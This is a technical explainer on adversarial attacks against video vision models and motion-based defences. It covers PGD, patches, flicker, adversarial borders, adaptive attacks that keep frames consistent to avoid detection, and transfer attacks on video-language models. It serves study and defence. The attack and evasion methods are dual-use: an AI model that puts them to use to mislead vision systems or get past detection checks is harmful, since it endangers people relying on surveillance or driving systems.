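# Robustness of vision systems to structured adversarial perturbations in video

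## Motion in video and how perturbations mislead vision models

A vision model for video takes a sequence of camera frames and produces an answer about them, such as the action a person is performing, the position of a car or the next movement of a robot arm. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to the scene or the image to mislead such a model. It can be faint noise spread over every pixel, or it can be a structured perturbation, which has a regular form in space or time, such as stripes, a flicker or simulated snow. The best-known kind is the adversarial patch, a small visible pattern, often printable, that an attacker optimises to cause errors wherever it appears.

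Consecutive frames of a real scene constrain one another, unlike separate photographs. When a camera moves past a wall, every brick shifts across the image by an amount that depends on the camera's path and the distance to the wall. A perturbation that shifts differently, or changes without shifting, might therefore be recognisable. A defence based on this must measure motion, usually as optical flow.

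### Optical flow and brightness constancy

Optical flow is the apparent displacement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. The classical method for computing it comes from *Determining Optical Flow* (Horn and Schunck, 1981), which defines flow as the movement of brightness patterns, not of objects. For example, when a plain, shaded sphere rotates, its surface moves but the shading stays in place, so the flow is zero. The University of Toronto course notes *Optical Flow* add the reverse case, in which a lamp moves near a stationary sphere. The lamp's reflection drifts across the surface, so the image contains flow even though the sphere is still.

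Most classical methods start from brightness constancy, the assumption that a point in the scene keeps its brightness as it moves between frames. Take an image with only one dimension. Let $I(x,t)$ be the brightness at position $x$ in frame $t$, and let the pattern move by $u$ pixels before the next frame. The assumption is then

$$I(x+u,\;t+1) = I(x,t).$$

For a small displacement, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the left-hand side as $I(x,t) + I_x u + I_t$. Here $I_x$ is the slope of the brightness across the image, and $I_t$ is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel from one frame to the next. Subtracting $I(x,t)$ from both sides leaves

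$$I_x u + I_t = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = -\frac{I_t}{I_x}.$$

Fleet and Weiss (2005) show the same result graphically. When the brightness curves of the two frames are plotted on one graph, the horizontal shift equals the vertical gap between them divided by the slope. This is exact for a straight ramp, but for a curved profile it is an approximation that gets worse as the displacement grows.

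Suppose the brightness in the first frame is $10x$, so the pixel at $x=5$ has brightness 50. The pattern then moves 2 pixels to the right, so the second frame is $10(x-2)$ and the same pixel has brightness 30. This gives $I_x = 10$, $I_t = -20$ and $u = 2$, which matches the actual motion.

If the pattern makes the same movement but the whole second frame is brightened by 10, the pixel at $x=5$ in that frame has brightness 40, $I_t$ is $-10$, and the formula gives $u=1$. The pattern moved exactly as before, but the change in brightness altered the estimated motion. Brightening by 20 would give $u=0$, and brightening by 30 would give $u=-1$, a movement to the left.

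In general, adding $b$ to the second frame shifts the estimate by $-b/I_x$, so the error is largest where the image has little contrast. If the slope were 1 instead of 10, the same brightening by 10 would turn a movement of 2 pixels to the right into one of 8 pixels to the left. A flicker attack changes brightness deliberately, but shadows and automatic exposure can cause the same error. The Toronto notes describe brightness constancy as "often violated by Mother Nature".

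### The aperture problem

A real image has two dimensions, and each pixel has a horizontal displacement $u$ and a vertical displacement $v$. The same derivation gives

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it cannot determine both. *Motion and Optic Flow* includes an exercise from a Georgia Tech lecture by Bobick in which $I_t=-5$, $I_x=2.5$ and $I_y=0$. The equation fixes $u$ at 2 but leaves $v$ free, so a vertical displacement of 0, 7 or $-100$ pixels fits equally well. Because $I_y=0$, the brightness varies only from left to right, as it does at a vertical edge, and moving such an edge up or down does not change the image.

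The same holds for a brightness gradient in any direction. The pairs $(u,v)$ that satisfy the equation lie on a straight line, and a single pixel determines only the component of motion along the gradient. That component has magnitude $|I_t|/\sqrt{I_x^2+I_y^2}$. The name "aperture problem" comes from looking at a moving line through a small hole. If the ends of the line are out of view, a viewer cannot tell how far it has slid along its own length.

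The missing information has to come from other pixels. The Lucas–Kanade method assumes that all pixels in a small window share one displacement and solves their equations together. Horn and Schunck assume instead that the flow varies smoothly, and look for the field that minimises

$$\iint \Big[(I_x u + I_y v + I_t)^2 + \alpha^2\big(|\nabla u|^2+|\nabla v|^2\big)\Big]\,dx\,dy.$$

The first term penalises violations of brightness constancy, the second penalises abrupt changes in the flow, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In an area of uniform brightness, the measured gradients are all zero, and the method fills in the velocities from the border inwards. The true flow changes abruptly where one object passes in front of another, and Horn and Schunck expected their method to have difficulty there.

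So a flow estimate at a pixel is partly a measurement and partly an assumption about its surroundings. An attacker can therefore disturb one part of the image to alter the estimate in another. Repeated patterns are especially ambiguous because stripes that move by one full period look as if they had not moved. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) traced successful patch attacks on one flow network to this kind of ambiguity.

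### Warping error and end-point error

There are two common ways to score a flow field, and they answer different questions. Warping error is the difference that remains when one frame is shifted by the estimated flow and compared with its neighbour. For two frames with $n$ pixels each, a common form is

$$E_{\text{warp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\big|\,I_{t+1}(x+u,\,y+v) - I_t(x,y)\,\big|.$$

A defender can compute this on any video, because it needs only the frames and the estimate. End-point error (EPE) is the average distance in pixels between two flow fields, usually the estimate $(\hat u,\hat v)$ and the truth $(u,v)$:

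$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\sqrt{(\hat u-u)^2+(\hat v-v)^2}.$$

EPE requires a reference field, and true flow is hard to obtain outside computer-generated scenes. When Ranjan, Janai and colleagues attacked flow networks on the KITTI driving dataset in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), they had about 32,000 raw frames but only 200 annotated ones. EPE is also an average, so it doesn't show how errors are distributed across the image. An EPE of 5 pixels may mean an error of 5 pixels everywhere, or of 50 pixels over a tenth of the image and none elsewhere.

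Applying both measures to the ramp example, where the true displacement is 2, gives these values:

| Second frame | Flow being scored | Warping error | EPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light unchanged | $u=2$ (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| Light unchanged | $u=1$ (wrong) | 10 | 1 |
| Brightened by 10 | $u=2$ (correct) | 10 | 0 |
| Brightened by 10 | $u=1$ (wrong) | 0 | 1 |

The two measures agree under steady light but disagree after the brightening, when the correct flow has a warping error of 10 and the wrong flow has none. A method that searches for the flow with the smallest warping error will therefore choose the wrong one.

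High warping error therefore shows that brightness constancy and the estimated flow are inconsistent, but not which of them failed. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022) make this point about flicker attacks in *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, where the error stays high even if the flow is right. Low warping error does not guarantee correct flow, since a clip of one constant colour has zero warping error under any flow. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues limit how far their defence may alter a video while reducing this error.

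### How a flow network works

Since about 2015, researchers have mostly estimated optical flow with neural networks instead of solving an equation for each new pair of frames. Teed and Deng (2020) introduced one such network, RAFT (Recurrent All-Pairs Field Transforms), and many later networks have adopted its iterative design. RAFT has three main parts.

The encoder is a convolutional network that converts each frame into a grid of 256-number feature vectors at one eighth of the original resolution. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 80 by 60, or 4,800 vectors. Each vector depends on a limited area of the image around its position, called its receptive field, and the size of that area matters for patch attacks. A second encoder of the same design extracts context from the first frame only.

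The correlation layer scores how well each patch of one frame matches patches of the next. If $g(I_1)$ and $g(I_2)$ are the two grids of features, the score for position $(i,j)$ in the first frame and $(k,l)$ in the second is the dot product

$$C_{ijkl} = \sum_h g(I_1)_{ijh}\; g(I_2)_{klh}.$$

RAFT computes a similarity score for every pair of positions in two frames, or about 23 million scores for a 640 by 480 frame. It also keeps versions of this table of scores averaged over blocks of 2, 4 and 8 positions in the second frame, so that it can find large displacements without losing small, fast objects.

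The refinement stage starts from a flow of zero everywhere. At each step it looks up the scores around where the current flow points, and a small recurrent unit computes a correction from these scores and the context features. The network adds the correction to the flow and repeats the step with the same weights. On the clean version of Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, Teed and Deng measured an EPE of 4.04 pixels after one update, 2.14 after three and 1.43 after 32. Running 200 updates reduced the error only to 1.40, so the estimate settles.

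Teed and Deng trained RAFT on scenes with known flow, penalising the distance between its predictions and the true flow without enforcing brightness constancy. RAFT compares learned features instead of raw brightness, so it need not make the mistake in the ramp example and could in principle learn to ignore a uniform brightening. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also copes with a deliberate perturbation. Every stage of the network is differentiable, which makes training possible but also lets an attacker who has the weights use the same derivatives.

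### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Write $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a video $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

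$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small enough to be hard to notice. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that the gradient indicates, once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many smaller steps, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

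$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value beyond the limit back to it. If a pixel has brightness 100, $\epsilon=4$, $\alpha=2$ and the gradient stays positive, the first two steps raise the brightness to 102 and then 104. A third step would raise it to 106, but the projection returns it to 104. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss surface, which a single large step cannot do.

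PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and attackers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on individual images of handwritten digits and small objects and found that the final losses were close together. This led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based method would do much better. These experiments on small images don't prove the conjecture, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Video gives attackers far more values to change. The clips Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, with 64 frames of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, each contain nearly 10 million.

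The choice of loss determines the kind of error an attack causes. An attack on an action classifier usually maximises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, to make the correct label unlikely. To damage optical flow estimates, Ranjan and colleagues minimised the cosine of the angle between the flow before and after the attack, which pushes the estimated motion towards the opposite direction. They allowed any change inside a small circle and none outside it, rather than a small change at every pixel. They optimised the pattern inside the circle, called an adversarial patch, over many frames, positions, rotations and sizes.

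What an attacker can do also depends on what the attacker knows:

- A **white-box attack** has full access to the model's weights and can therefore compute exact gradients.
- A **black-box attack** can only observe the model's outputs or use substitute models, in the hope that a perturbation computed on the substitute also works on the target.
- A **universal perturbation** is one fixed perturbation meant to work on many videos without being recomputed. Usage varies here: Ranjan and colleagues call a patch "universal" because they optimised it against two networks at once.
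- An **adaptive attack** is one whose designer knows the defence. If the defence looks for high warping error, for instance, the attacker can subtract that error from the loss, so that PGD favours perturbations that fool the model and leave the frames consistent.

A single attack may be white-box, universal and adaptive at once. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on which of these labels apply. Schrodi and colleagues could steer flow networks towards any flow field they chose when they had the weights and the input images, but they found the same networks robust to universal perturbations of the whole image.

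### When does a perturbation move unlike the scene?

A defence based on motion depends on the perturbation moving differently from real scene content. When a car drives forward, the camera's own movement makes the road, trees and signs stream outwards in the image, a flow pattern called camera-induced motion. A patch stuck to the windscreen stays on the same pixels, so it has zero flow while everything around it moves. Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches under this condition by pasting the pattern at the same place in both frames. A defender who knows the camera's motion can look for regions with unexpected zero flow, although dirt on the glass also stays on the same pixels.

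A patch fixed to a wall or a traffic sign moves exactly as a harmless sticker would, so its own motion contains no sign of an attack, however accurately a defender measures it. Ranjan and colleagues treated the patch this way in their black-box tests, as part of the static scene, and used the camera's motion and the depth of the scene to work out where it should appear in the second frame. Flicker and noise computed separately for each frame are easier to detect from motion, because they change the brightness of the image without following any surface.

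A perturbation can also be detected indirectly, when it corrupts the flow estimate around it. In one example from Ranjan and colleagues, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the estimates of FlowNetC, an early flow network, over about half of the frame. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in an action classifier, where noise optimised only to change the predicted label also distorted the flow. They built their defence on the resulting inconsistency.

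Their classifier, however, received only the flow that RAFT computed, so the noise could change the label only by changing the flow. If a model works directly on the pixels, a perturbation may mislead it while leaving the flow almost intact. An adaptive attacker can aim for this by adding a penalty on changes in the flow to the loss that PGD maximises.

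## Listing perturbations by how they change over time

Designers should write down what an attacker can do before they choose a defence. For example, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants a surveillance system to miss one action, such as shoplifting, but still recognise everything else, because a run of strange labels could alert the staff. The attacker has the model and its training data, and can add faint noise to each frame by intercepting the stream or installing malware, but cannot know which frame the classifier will start each clip on.

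A description like this answers five questions:

1. Where does the change enter: the scene, the camera, the video stream or a stored file?
2. What does the attacker know about the model and the defence?
3. Does the attacker know which frame the model will treat as the first?
4. Which errors count as success, and must the other outputs stay correct?
5. How large or visible may the change be?

The answers can determine the choice of defence before any motion is measured. If the attacker can only reach the network carrying the video, a camera that cryptographically signs its frames would expose the tampering. Signing does not help against a poster in the scene, because the frames that show it are authentic. An attacker who can only put up a poster cannot add noise that changes with every frame.

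### Brightness and geometry

Let $\delta_t(x,y)$ be the brightness that a perturbation adds at pixel $(x,y)$ of frame $t$, and let the surface visible there move by $(u,v)$ pixels before the next frame. If the clean video satisfies brightness constancy, the same surface point in the perturbed video changes in brightness by

$$r = \delta_{t+1}(x+u,\,y+v) - \delta_t(x,y).$$

With the correct flow, the warping error at that pixel is $|r|$. If noise adds 4 brightness levels to a point in the first frame and subtracts 4 from the same point in the second, $r$ is $-8$. A sticker moves with the surface under it, so its $r$ is zero.

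The perturbation may also break the geometry of the scene's motion by adding something that moves in a way the camera's path and the real objects could not produce. This is separate from changing brightness, since a flicker changes the brightness of every point without making anything in the image move incorrectly.

| Perturbation | Breaks brightness constancy? | Breaks the geometry of the scene's motion? | What the attacker needs | Shown outside the computer? |
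|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise computed afresh for each frame | Yes, between all frames | Yes, it follows no surface | Control of the stream or file; weights of the model or a substitute | Digital only |
| Noise in a few frames | Only on entering and leaving those frames | Only there | The same | Digital only |
| One pattern repeated in every frame | Only where the scene moves | Yes if the scene moves, because the pattern stays still | The same, but not the start of the clip | Yes, as a sticker on a camera |
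| One border around every frame | Not inside the picture | No more than a black bar does | Control of the file; weights | Digital only |
| Flickering colour shift | Yes, across the whole frame | No | Control of the lighting or the file; weights | Yes, with an LED bulb |
| Pattern printed on a surface | No, apart from ordinary changes of light | No | A surface in view; weights of the model or a substitute | Yes |
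| Particles or light with their own movement | Yes, where they pass | Usually | Control of the file, or of a light source | Digital only for simulated snow |

### Noise that changes from frame to frame

When an attacker runs PGD on a clip, the noise differs in every frame and also depends on where the clip begins. Li and colleagues showed this on C3D, an action classifier that takes 16 frames at a time. They ran a similar iterative attack on clips that started at 16 different points in each video and compared the noise it added to the same frame. When that frame was at different positions in two clips, the average correlation was only 0.17 to 0.47, compared with 1 for identical noise. The attack succeeded less often when the classifier started its clip a few frames away from where the attacker had assumed. A defender can exploit this by choosing the starting frame at random.

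Averaging neighbouring frames is another cheap countermeasure. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) defines a retention rate for how much of a perturbation survives such a filter:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert E(T(V')) - E(T(V))\rVert^2}{\lVert E(V') - E(V)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the clean video, $V'$ the perturbed one, $T$ the filter and $E$ an encoder that turns video into features. In the paper, people perturb videos to protect them from use in video generators, so the averaging is the attack, but the same ratio is useful for defending a classifier. In the simplified case where $E$ returns the pixels unchanged, noise that alternates between $+4$ and $-4$ cancels when the filter averages each frame with the next, so $\rho=0$. A constant $+4$ is unchanged by the filter, so $\rho=1$. Averaging also blurs moving objects, which limits how much averaging a defender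 can use.

Some attacks alter only a few frames. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son et al., 2023) describes an earlier attack that adds noise to a single vulnerable frame. A clip of 64 frames has 63 pairs of neighbouring frames, and altering one frame in the middle disturbs two of them. Averaging the warping error over the whole clip will dilute this signal, so the check should also measure the worst pair. However, a camera flash or a cut between scenes also produces an isolated peak in the warping error.

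### One pattern in every frame

Li and colleagues found two ways around the dependence on the starting frame. In both, they trained a generator network against a fixed classifier, C3D, to produce a universal perturbation limited to 10 brightness levels. The first is a loop of 16 noise frames, trained under every cyclic shift so that it works wherever the clip begins. They targeted "applying lipstick", one of the 101 actions in UCF-101, a dataset of YouTube videos. Averaged over all starting points, the loop made C3D miss 84% of the lipstick clips, compared with 68.26% for noise trained without the shifts. C3D still labelled 87.52% of the other clips correctly.

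The second version adds a single noise frame to every frame of the video. It did about as well, with C3D missing 87.58% of the lipstick clips and getting 83.37% of the others right. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, the repeated frame made the classifier miss 84.64% of the clips of a hand sliding right. It was weaker on "shaking hand", where C3D missed 70.92% of the clips, compared with 79.03% for the loop. That attack was also hardly stealthy, since only 54.83% of the clips of other gestures kept their correct label.

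Li and colleagues' explanation is that the tasks differ in how much they depend on movement. They suspect that C3D recognises the actions in UCF-101 mainly from appearance, which a constant pattern can disturb. In the gesture dataset, sliding a hand to the right closely resembles sliding two fingers to the right, but no other gesture moves like a shaking hand.

A constant pattern is hard for a motion check to detect when the camera is fixed. The pattern adds the same amount to a given background point in every frame, so $r$ is zero there. Only moving people and objects change in brightness as they pass under the pattern. When the camera moves, the pattern stays fixed in the frame while the scene moves behind it. The attacker may not need access to the video stream. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) cites a physical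 attack that uses a sticker on the camera.

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, leave the picture alone and put the same thin, coloured border around every frame. Their attacker uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past a website's filter without spoiling them for viewers. With access to the weights, they trained one border for all of UCF-101 and tested it on a classifier that takes clips of 112 by 112 pixels:

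| Border width in pixels | Accuracy with optimised border | Accuracy with random border |
|---|---|---|
| No border | 85.95% | 85.95% |
| 1 | 65.77% | 82.57% |
| 2 | 22.12% | 80.53% |
| 3 | 9.45% | 81.11% |
| 4 | 2.05% | 79.74% |

The random borders did little harm, so most of the damage came from the optimised pattern. At a width of 4 pixels, the border makes up about 13% of the enlarged frame. It doesn't change the optical flow inside the picture. Zero flow in the border isn't evidence of an attack, because black bars and captions don't move either. A defender can crop the border without estimating any motion.

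### A colour shift that flickers

Pony and colleagues add the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and change the offset from frame to frame. They use the model's weights to attack I3D, an action classifier that takes 90 frames. The attacker has to optimise only 270 numbers, three for each frame, compared with more than 13 million for noise on every pixel.

When Pony and colleagues computed a separate flicker for each video, I3D misclassified every one. The average offset was 1.0% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. A universal flicker made I3D misclassify 93.0% of videos, but its average offset was 15.5%. Someone flickering a lamp cannot synchronise it with the classifier's clips, so Pony and colleagues also trained a time-invariant version, using random cyclic shifts much as Li and colleagues had done. It succeeded on 83.1% of videos with an average offset of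 18.0%, or about 46 levels, which people can see.

Any strong flicker would have some of this effect. With offsets capped at 20% of the range, random flicker between the extreme values fooled I3D on 48.0% of videos, compared with 93.0% for the optimised, synchronised flicker. With a 5% cap, the rates were 12.2% and 26.2% respectively. A defence therefore has to handle flicker in general as well as the optimised pattern.

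Pony and colleagues then tested the attack physically, using a colour-changing LED bulb to light a person performing actions. In one recording, I3D labelled ironing as drawing while the bulb flickered. After the flicker stopped, it returned to the correct label once 90 unaffected frames had filled its buffer. The main paper shows individual recordings but gives no success rate for them, so the 83.1% applies only to digital video.

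A motion check depends on how much the perturbation changes between neighbouring frames. The time-invariant flicker changed by an average of 14.0% of the range, or about 36 levels. On the earlier brightness ramp with a slope of 10, this would shift the classical flow estimate by 3.6 pixels. The flicker made for a single video changed by only 0.83%, or about 2 levels. That would shift the estimate by 0.2 pixels and could easily be mistaken for sensor noise.

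Subtracting each frame's average colour would remove the digital flicker exactly, except at pixels already at the limit of the range. The classifier would have to be able to work with the resulting frames. Subtraction would not fully remove the effect of a real lamp, because a lamp brightens a nearby white wall more than a dark coat.

### Patterns and lights in the scene

A printed pattern passes both the brightness and the geometry test, for the same reason as the sticker on a wall described earlier. Żołna and colleagues note that an early patch designed for real-world use had to cover at least 10% of an image to succeed 90% of the time. The attacker doesn't always need the target's weights. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reviews earlier work in which physical patches made for one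 driving model also misled others, most strongly when the models shared an image encoder.

Falling particles and moving lights are easier to separate from the scene because they move independently of it. Snowflakes drift across the image regardless of how far away the wall behind them is. A moving spot of light changes the brightness of a surface that stays still, like the reflection drifting over the stationary sphere. But real snow and headlights behave the same way, so a motion check might isolate the flakes but could not tell from their movement alone whether somebody had optimised their positions.

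### Attacks that break consistency and attacks that preserve it

Some attackers make inconsistency between frames part of their objective. Neighbouring frames in natural video produce similar features in an image network, and Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this similarity without needing videos or a video model. They added a different noise frame to each of several copies of a still image and treated the copies as a short video. They then adjusted the noise to make the features of neighbouring copies less similar to each other and to those of the clean image.

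The resulting universal perturbation, limited to 16 brightness levels, had an average success rate of 79.31% against six classifiers on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions, and 51.96% on UCF-101. An older method that Kim and colleagues adapted for comparison, which has no term for consistency, reached 65.90% on Kinetics-400 and 30.48% on UCF-101. The Kinetics figures may be too high, because the six classifiers mislabelled an average of 28.6% of the clean clips, and the success rate, defined as the rate of misclassification, may include those errors.

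In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack systems built on an open-source video backbone, a general-purpose network that developers download and adapt. The attacker has the backbone's weights but knows nothing about the adapted system or its task. The attack reduced average precision from about 50% to 1.23% on four systems that locate actions in long videos.

The method combines three losses, including a consistency loss that lowers the similarity between neighbouring frames. When Lu and colleagues left out the consistency loss, the precision was 1.42%, almost as low as with all three. Leaving out the contrastive loss, which compares clean and altered frames, raised it to 9.07%. So an attacker who expected a motion check could drop the consistency loss with very little loss of effectiveness, although the remaining noise would still differ from frame to frame.

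The 2026 attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues applies the idea to video-language models, which take video and text and answer in text. It computes the noise on a substitute model, so it needs no access to the target. The first stage selects the frames that best match a caption and perturbs the objects in them. The second stage finds moving regions by subtracting neighbouring frames and makes the features there less consistent over time. On the driving-video dataset BDD100K, the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL rose from 45% after the first stage to 84.2% after the second. Against Dolphin, a model made for driving, it rose only from 37.6% to 47.1% on a different dataset, nuScenes.

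These numbers are weaker evidence about consistency than the ablation by Lu and colleagues, because the second stage perturbs a video that the first has already altered. Bin Jahlan and colleagues also measure the attack's success by how few words the answers before and after it share, so a correct answer in different words might count as a success.

All three attacks define consistency by a network's features rather than by warping error, so their noise can still badly violate brightness constancy. Kim and colleagues limited the noise to 16 levels in either direction, which allows it to change the brightness of a surface point by up to 32 levels between frames.

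Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead try to keep the frames consistent in *ReToMe-VA*. They use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise in steps. They convert each frame into the generator's internal representation, alter it during the last 5 of 20 steps to mislead a classifier, and let the generator rebuild the frame. This slightly changes textures, such as that of knitted yarn. Altering each frame separately would make the texture flicker, so they match similar patches across frames and make them share features inside the generator. The same piece of yarn then receives nearly the same alteration in each frame.

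Gao and colleagues computed the attack on one classifier and tried it on eight others, where it succeeded in 54.59% of cases on average. The next best method reached 41.91%. They also used optical flow to warp each frame to the next and measured the mean squared difference. Their attack scored 58.66, while eight others ranged from 57.50 to 95.58. The only attack with a lower score succeeded against the other classifiers 10.81% of the time. They gave no score for the unaltered clips, so the comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how close any of them comes to natural video.

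Consistent alterations are harder for a motion check to detect because ordinary video also has warping error $r$. Shadows, compression and surfaces coming into view all contribute to it, so the check's threshold must be above that level to avoid constant false alarms. Noise that differs from frame to frame can exceed the threshold, but an alteration that follows the surface adds almost nothing to $r$. Averaging frames along the motion does not remove such an alteration, since every frame carries the same change.

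Patch matching may fail where an object turns or disappears behind another, and a check might find inconsistencies there. Gao and colleagues did not test this. They tried five defences, none based on motion. The most effective was DiffPure, a purification method that uses a diffusion model, which reduced the average attack success rate from 54.59% to 40.97%.

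## Separating scene motion from camera motion and disturbances

Suppose a moving camera films a street, and between two frames a row of houses shifts 4 pixels to the right in the image. A car on the street shifts 9 pixels to the right. A mark fixed to the image, such as a sticker on the lens, does not shift at all, and a pattern printed on one of the walls shifts 4 pixels with the wall. Camera-motion compensation subtracts the camera-induced motion, here $(4,0)$, from every flow vector:

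| Item | Measured flow | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | $(4,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Car | $(9,0)$ | $(5,0)$ |
| Sticker on the lens | $(0,0)$ | $(-4,0)$ |
| Pattern printed on a wall | $(4,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The sticker stands out, as a defender would hope, but the car stands out more. The printed pattern is now indistinguishable from the houses.

In practice, the defender does not know the value $(4,0)$ and has to work it out from the video. The usual procedure has four steps:

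1. Estimate the optical flow at every pixel.
2. Fit a model of the camera-induced motion, using a method that tolerates pixels that do not follow it.
3. Subtract the model's prediction from the flow at each pixel.
4. Group neighbouring pixels whose remaining motion is similar.

The second step is the hardest, because the flow also contains the motion of everything else in the scene.

### Fitting the dominant motion

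The standard way to fit a model to data is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the model is a single shift for the whole image, the least-squares answer is the average flow. If the houses and the printed pattern cover 70% of the image, the car 20% and the sticker 10%, the average horizontal flow is 4.6 pixels, which matches nothing in the scene. Subtracting it would make the houses appear to drift 0.6 pixels to the left.

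Black and Anandan (1996), in *The Robust Estimation of Multiple Motions*, demonstrated the problem on a real video. A stationary camera films a person walking behind a plant, so the plant and background have zero flow, while the person moves about 0.79 pixels to the left per frame. Least squares gave $(-0.19,\,0.02)$ for the whole image, which lies between the two motions. Their robust method gave $(-0.03,\,0.00)$, close to the true value for the plant and background. They then looked for a second consistent motion among the pixels the first fit had rejected, and obtained $(-0.77,\,-0.03)$ for the person.

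A robust method replaces the squared error with a function that levels off, so that a few large errors cannot dominate the fit. One common choice is

$$\rho(r) = \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2 + r^2},$$

where $r$ is the error and $\sigma$ sets the size at which an error starts to count as an outlier. With $\sigma=1$, an error of 5 pixels costs 0.96 and an error of 50 pixels costs just under 1. In the street example, the average squared error is 6.24 for a shift of 4.6 pixels and 6.60 for a shift of 4, so least squares prefers the wrong value. The average robust cost is 0.47 for 4.6 and 0.29 for 4, so the robust method prefers the right one.

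A single shift is too simple for most camera movements. Black and Anandan also use an affine model, in which the flow varies linearly across the image:

$$u = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y, \qquad v = a_3 + a_4x + a_5y.$$

These six numbers can describe a zoom or a rotation of the image as well as a shift. Fitting them reliably requires a large region, but a larger region is more likely to contain several motions. Black and Anandan call this dilemma the generalised aperture problem.

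Repeating the fit on the rejected pixels divides a video into layers, each with its own motion. A layer can consist of disconnected areas, like the person behind the plant, who was visible only through gaps in the leaves. It can also be something other than an object. Black and Anandan's first fit also rejected the person's shadow, and their list of other common causes of multiple motions includes reflections and transparent surfaces.

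The dominant motion is the one that fits the most evidence, which is not always the camera's. If the car were a bus filling 70% of the frame, a robust fit would return $(9,0)$. After subtracting this motion, the bus would appear to stand still and the houses would appear to move 5 pixels to the left.

### Depth and parallax

The houses in the example are all at the same distance. When a camera moves sideways by a distance $T$ without turning, a static point at depth $Z$ shifts by

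$$u = \frac{fT}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f=1000$ and a movement of 4 cm, houses 10 m away shift by 4 pixels, a lamp post 5 m away by 8, and a church 20 m away by 2. This variation with depth is called parallax. Subtracting $(4,0)$ leaves the post with $(4,0)$ and the church with $(-2,0)$, although neither has moved. A post about 4.4 m away would shift by 9 pixels, exactly like the car.

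*Seeing as Humans Do* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides flow into regions that each move roughly like a flat surface, and uses them to teach a network what objects look like. The paper notes that parallax can turn a static part of the scene into such a region. A separate mask around a lamp post is useful as training data, but it would be a false alarm for a defender who treats every separate motion as suspicious.

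Epipolar geometry accounts for parallax without requiring the depth. A point in the first frame could be at any distance along a line of sight from the camera. Seen from the camera's second position, that line of sight projects to a line in the image, called the epipolar line. If the point is static, it must appear somewhere on this line, and its depth determines where. The condition is

$$\mathbf{x}'^{\top} F\, \mathbf{x} = 0,$$

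where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the point's positions in the two frames, each written with a 1 as a third coordinate. The fundamental matrix $F$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that depends on the camera and its movement. A match far from its epipolar line must belong to something that moved, or to an error in the flow.

Eight matches are enough to compute $F$, but only if all eight come from the static scene. RANSAC (random sample consensus) picks eight at random, computes $F$, and counts how many other matches agree with it. It repeats this many times and keeps the $F$ with the most agreeing matches. If 70% of the matches are static, a sample contains only static ones with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%, so 78 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one such sample. If only half are static, the same chance requires 1,177 attempts.

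*RoDyGS* (2024) describes an earlier system, RoDynRF, that works this way. It estimates flow with RAFT, fits $F$ with RANSAC and marks pixels with a high error as moving. The masks were reliable on older benchmarks but often failed on two datasets with large movements between frames. *RoMo* (2024) uses the epipolar test only to make a first guess at which pixels are static. A classifier then learns from these noisy labels and from the features of a pre-trained video segmentation network. The resulting masks improve the next estimate of the geometry, and the cycle repeats.

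Better flow cannot fix the test when the camera rotates without changing position, because there is no parallax and $F$ is not uniquely determined. A single transformation of the whole image then describes the static scene's apparent motion, so the simpler subtraction is the better choice.

In the street example, the epipolar test would detect nothing. The camera moves sideways without turning, so every epipolar line is horizontal, and so are all four flow vectors. The car is consistent with a static object 4.4 m away, and the sticker with a static object infinitely far away. The sticker would pass the test for any direction of travel, as long as the camera does not turn. Without rotation, an infinitely distant point stays where it is in the image, so every epipolar line passes through the starting position of its point, and a mark with zero flow always satisfies the condition. A dashboard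 camera on a straight road comes close to this case.

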